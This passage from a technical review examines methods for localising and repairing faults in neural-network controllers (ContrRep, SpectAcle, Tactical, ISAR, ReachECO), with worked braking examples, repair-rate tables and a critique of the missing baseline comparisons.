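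Lyu and colleagues suggest that the non-faulty weights helped because a longer list comes with a larger search population, which explores more candidates. The extra weights also give the search more ways to compensate for the faults. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the population always grew with the list.

The averages also obscure some cases where repair broke passing tests. With two non-faulty weights on the list, ContrRep fixed about 21 of the larger fuel controller's 65 failing tests but broke about 12 of its 35 passing ones. It broke almost no passing tests for the cruise controllers.

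Compensation must have played a large part in these repairs, because ContrRep could rarely have restored the original weights. Suppose a network's weights range from −1 to 1, and a fault replaces a weight of 0.5 with a random value from that range. The search can return to 0.5 only if the faulty value is between 0.25 and 1, because it can at most halve or double a weight and can't change its sign. The chance of that is 37.5%, and it is no higher for any other original value. For ten such faults, the chance that all the original values are within reach is less than one in 18,000. Even with a perfect list of faulty weights, the search usually has to find a new combination of values that passes the tests.

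### Repair with lists from SpectAcle and Tactical

For the SpectAcle experiment, Lyu and colleagues took the most complex controller for each plant and repaired three faulty versions of it, apparently with one, three and five injected faults. ContrRep produced these safety rates:

| Controller and specification | One fault | Three faults | Five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 2, gap and speed | 73% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 55% → 100% |
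| Fuel 2, 20% limit | 47% → 100% | 21% → 100% | 53% → 82% |
| Condenser 2 | 16% → 100% | 74% → 100% | 82% → 100% |
| Tank 2 | 68% → 100% | 64% → 100% | 44% → 100% |

These repairs look better than those in the original ContrRep experiment, where the lists included every fault and at most four non-faulty weights. The difference is more likely due to the number of faults than to better lists from SpectAcle, since controllers with up to five faults are probably easier to repair than controllers with ten.

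Lyu and colleagues also used their knowledge of the injected faults to choose the lists. For each faulty controller, they picked the localisation result with the shortest list that included all of the faults. An engineer would not know the faults when choosing the settings and the length of the list, and would often get a list that leaves some of them out.

The experiment therefore shows that ContrRep can usually repair a controller when the faulty weights are on the list. It gives little evidence of how often SpectAcle's ordinary lists would lead to a repair. Someone could measure this by using one setting and one list length for all 6,067 faulty controllers, or for a random sample.

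In the Tactical paper, Lyu and colleagues repaired 12 controllers with injected faults and the six that had trained poorly. All 18 reached a safety rate of 100%. The six poorly trained controllers are the most valuable cases because their faults resemble those an engineer would face. Their repair shows that changing part of a network can be enough to make it pass its tests, even when training has set all its weights together.

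But the repairs can't show that Tactical found the faulty neurons in those six controllers, because the errors may not be confined to particular neurons. If every weight in a layer is slightly too small, raising a few of them a lot may have the same effect as raising all of them a little. The repair would then succeed even though the other weights were still too small.

### How an innocent weight can repair a failure

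The single-neuron braking rule from the earlier example has a speed weight of 0.75 and a gap weight of −1. Suppose the speed weight should have been 0.85, but the list of suspects includes only the gap weight.

ContrRep can move the gap weight anywhere between −2 and −0.5, and setting it to −0.9 prevents the original violation. If the other tests are similar, the safety rate reaches 100% even though the speed weight is still wrong.

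The two possible repairs differ in other situations. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s and the lead car at 22.2 m/s. Full braking at 2 m/s² removes the difference of 7.8 m/s while the gap shrinks by another 7.8²/(2 × 2) = 15.2 metres. Ignoring the short delay between decisions, the results are:

| Repair | Gap when braking starts (m) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight restored to 0.85 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
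| Gap weight changed to −0.9 | 25.0 | 9.8 |

Changing the non-faulty weight removes the known failure but leaves another that restoring the faulty weight would have prevented. ContrRep has no basis for selecting the better repair, because both pass every test in the suite.

Compensating for a fault by changing other weights is easier in a controller than working around a single wrong line in a program, because many different combinations of weights can satisfy the safety limit. A successful repair therefore shows that the listed weights have enough influence to correct the behaviour, but not that they caused the error.

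### The missing comparisons

The obvious control is to give ContrRep the same number of randomly chosen weights, with the same search budget. Neither the ContrRep paper nor the SpectAcle paper reports such a comparison. Every list in the ContrRep paper includes all ten faults, and the SpectAcle results give only the safety rates before and after repair. Sohn and colleagues had already compared Arachne's choices with random ones. A comparison with random neurons would be especially useful for the badly trained controllers, which have no known list of faults.

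If changing the listed weights repaired the controller better than changing random ones, that would be good evidence that the list is useful for repair, but it wouldn't prove that the listed weights were faulty, because changing any influential weight alters the car's behaviour. A second control could therefore change the most influential weights instead. The SpectAcle localisation experiment lacked this baseline too.

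The most direct test would be to replace the injected faults in SpectAcle's list with non-faulty weights. If ContrRep still reached 100%, the original repair's success would not be evidence that SpectAcle had found the faults. If it failed much more often, the original results would be considerably more convincing.

Repaired controllers also need to be tested on new runs. In the ContrRep paper, Lyu and colleagues report the safety rate on the same 100 tests that guided the search. The chosen controller is the best of at least 2,500 candidates on those tests, so its score is probably too high. The SpectAcle repair results also appear to come from the same tests used for localisation. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues evaluated AUTOREPAIR on 1,000 new runs, and no repaired controller reached 100%, although the method and controllers were different.

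Even a perfect score on 100 new tests would leave some doubt. A controller that fails 3% of the time, which would be far too often for a car, has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests in a row.

### Repairing every weight while protecting what works

Some repair methods don't need a list of suspect weights. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025), by Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, who also developed causal repair, presents incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), which can change every weight and bias in a network. ISAR is designed mainly to avoid causing a new failure while fixing another, so the behaviour to protect is chosen in advance.

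ISAR works as follows:

1. It divides the possible starting states into small regions.
2. A verifier tries to prove that every run from a region satisfies the specification. ISAR protects the regions that pass.
3. It simulates runs from random starting states in each region, and marks a region for repair if any of them fails.
4. It picks the marked region with the highest total robustness, which is probably the easiest to repair.
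5. It adds small random changes to all the network's parameters. It keeps changes that improve a combined score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.
6. It rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail.
7. When a region no longer has any failing samples, ISAR protects it as well and moves on to another. At the end, it runs the verifier again.

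The combined score for a set of parameters θ is

e(θ) = average of ρ over the region to repair + λ × average of log ρ over the protected regions,

where both averages use sampled runs and λ sets the importance of protection. The logarithm makes narrow passes expensive. Reducing a protected run's robustness from 10 to 9 lowers its logarithm by about 0.1, but reducing it from 1.1 to 0.1 lowers it by 2.4. Because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, ISAR substitutes a large penalty, such as −1,000, when a protected run fails.

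Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The vehicle's network takes two measurements as input and has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, with 1,185 weights and biases. They divided the starting states into 2,000 regions. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the regions with sampled failures and preserved the proof of safety for every region that had one. On the mountain car, it also preserved all the proofs but repaired only 23.5% of the failing regions. None of the methods they compared it with preserved every proof.

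The guarantee covers only the regions that pass the final verification. ISAR uses samples to guide its search, so it might not detect until the end that a protected region can no longer be proved safe. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although it didn't happen in either experiment. They also count a region as repaired if 100 sampled runs from it succeed, even when the verifier can't prove that the whole region is safe.

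ISAR's result on the underwater vehicle shows that a search can repair a network of over a thousand parameters without information about which of them are faulty. Ranking the parameters by suspected fault might still make the search faster or the changes smaller.

### Changing the controller only where verification fails

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a method, ReachECO, that chooses the situations in which a controller should act differently, without considering its weights. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one action for each cell. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent like ordinary networks but consist of small logic tables that a digital circuit can reproduce exactly.

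The verifier starts with boxes that cover all the permitted starting states. For each box, it computes a larger box that is certain to include every state the system could reach by the next decision, and repeats this step by step. If no box ever touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe. When a box does touch one, ReachECO tries to repair the controller:

1. It looks for another action that would keep the states in the last safe box out of danger.
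2. If no action works, it goes back one decision and looks for a safe sequence of two actions, then three, and so on.
3. It records states from which no action can prevent a violation, so that it can avoid them later.
4. It collects the safe options for all the failures it has found. A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferring actions close to the original ones.
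5. It adds a correction to the controller's output in the changed cells and resumes verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

In the braking example, ReachECO would go back from the last decision before the onset, at t = 6.3 s, to the last chance to recover, at t = 4.7 s. The method therefore doesn't need to identify which of the earlier decisions was wrong. It intervenes as late as possible, unless a conflict between repairs forces it further back.

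Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is safe from every permitted starting state, either for a fixed number of decisions or indefinitely, provided the model of the plant is correct. ReachECO always stops, but it may return "unknown". If it tries every possible action, it will find a repair whenever some choice of actions for the existing cells would pass its safety check. That check can reject a safe controller because the boxes include states that the system can't reach.

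The researchers trained five cruise controllers to avoid hitting a lead car that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they would stay safe indefinitely. When the researchers specified only that a collision was unsafe, repair took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the controller's behaviour. Most of the changes were near the boundary beyond which braking comes too late. When the researchers supplied that boundary, repair took 2 seconds on average and changed 8% of the behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller with the same information also led to a proof of safety, but it changed 97% of the behaviour.

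In another experiment, a controller steered a car around two obstacles without failing in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three decisions. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, and the new controller passed verification after 42 seconds. Some of those cells cover situations that almost never occurred in the sampled runs. The original actions may have been dangerous in rare cases, or they may have been safe and the boxes too large. Even a proven repair can therefore change behaviour that was already safe.

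ReachECO has much stricter requirements than ContrRep. It needs reliable bounds on how the plant moves, whereas ContrRep needs only a simulator. It also needs the safety requirement written as states to avoid, which fits the ten-metre rule better than the rule about recovering within five seconds. Its experiments cover systems with few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a safe correction has to start many decisions before the violation.

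ReachECO keeps the whole original network in the repaired controller and only adds corrections to its output. The repair therefore removes the failures without giving any information about which internal parts were at fault.
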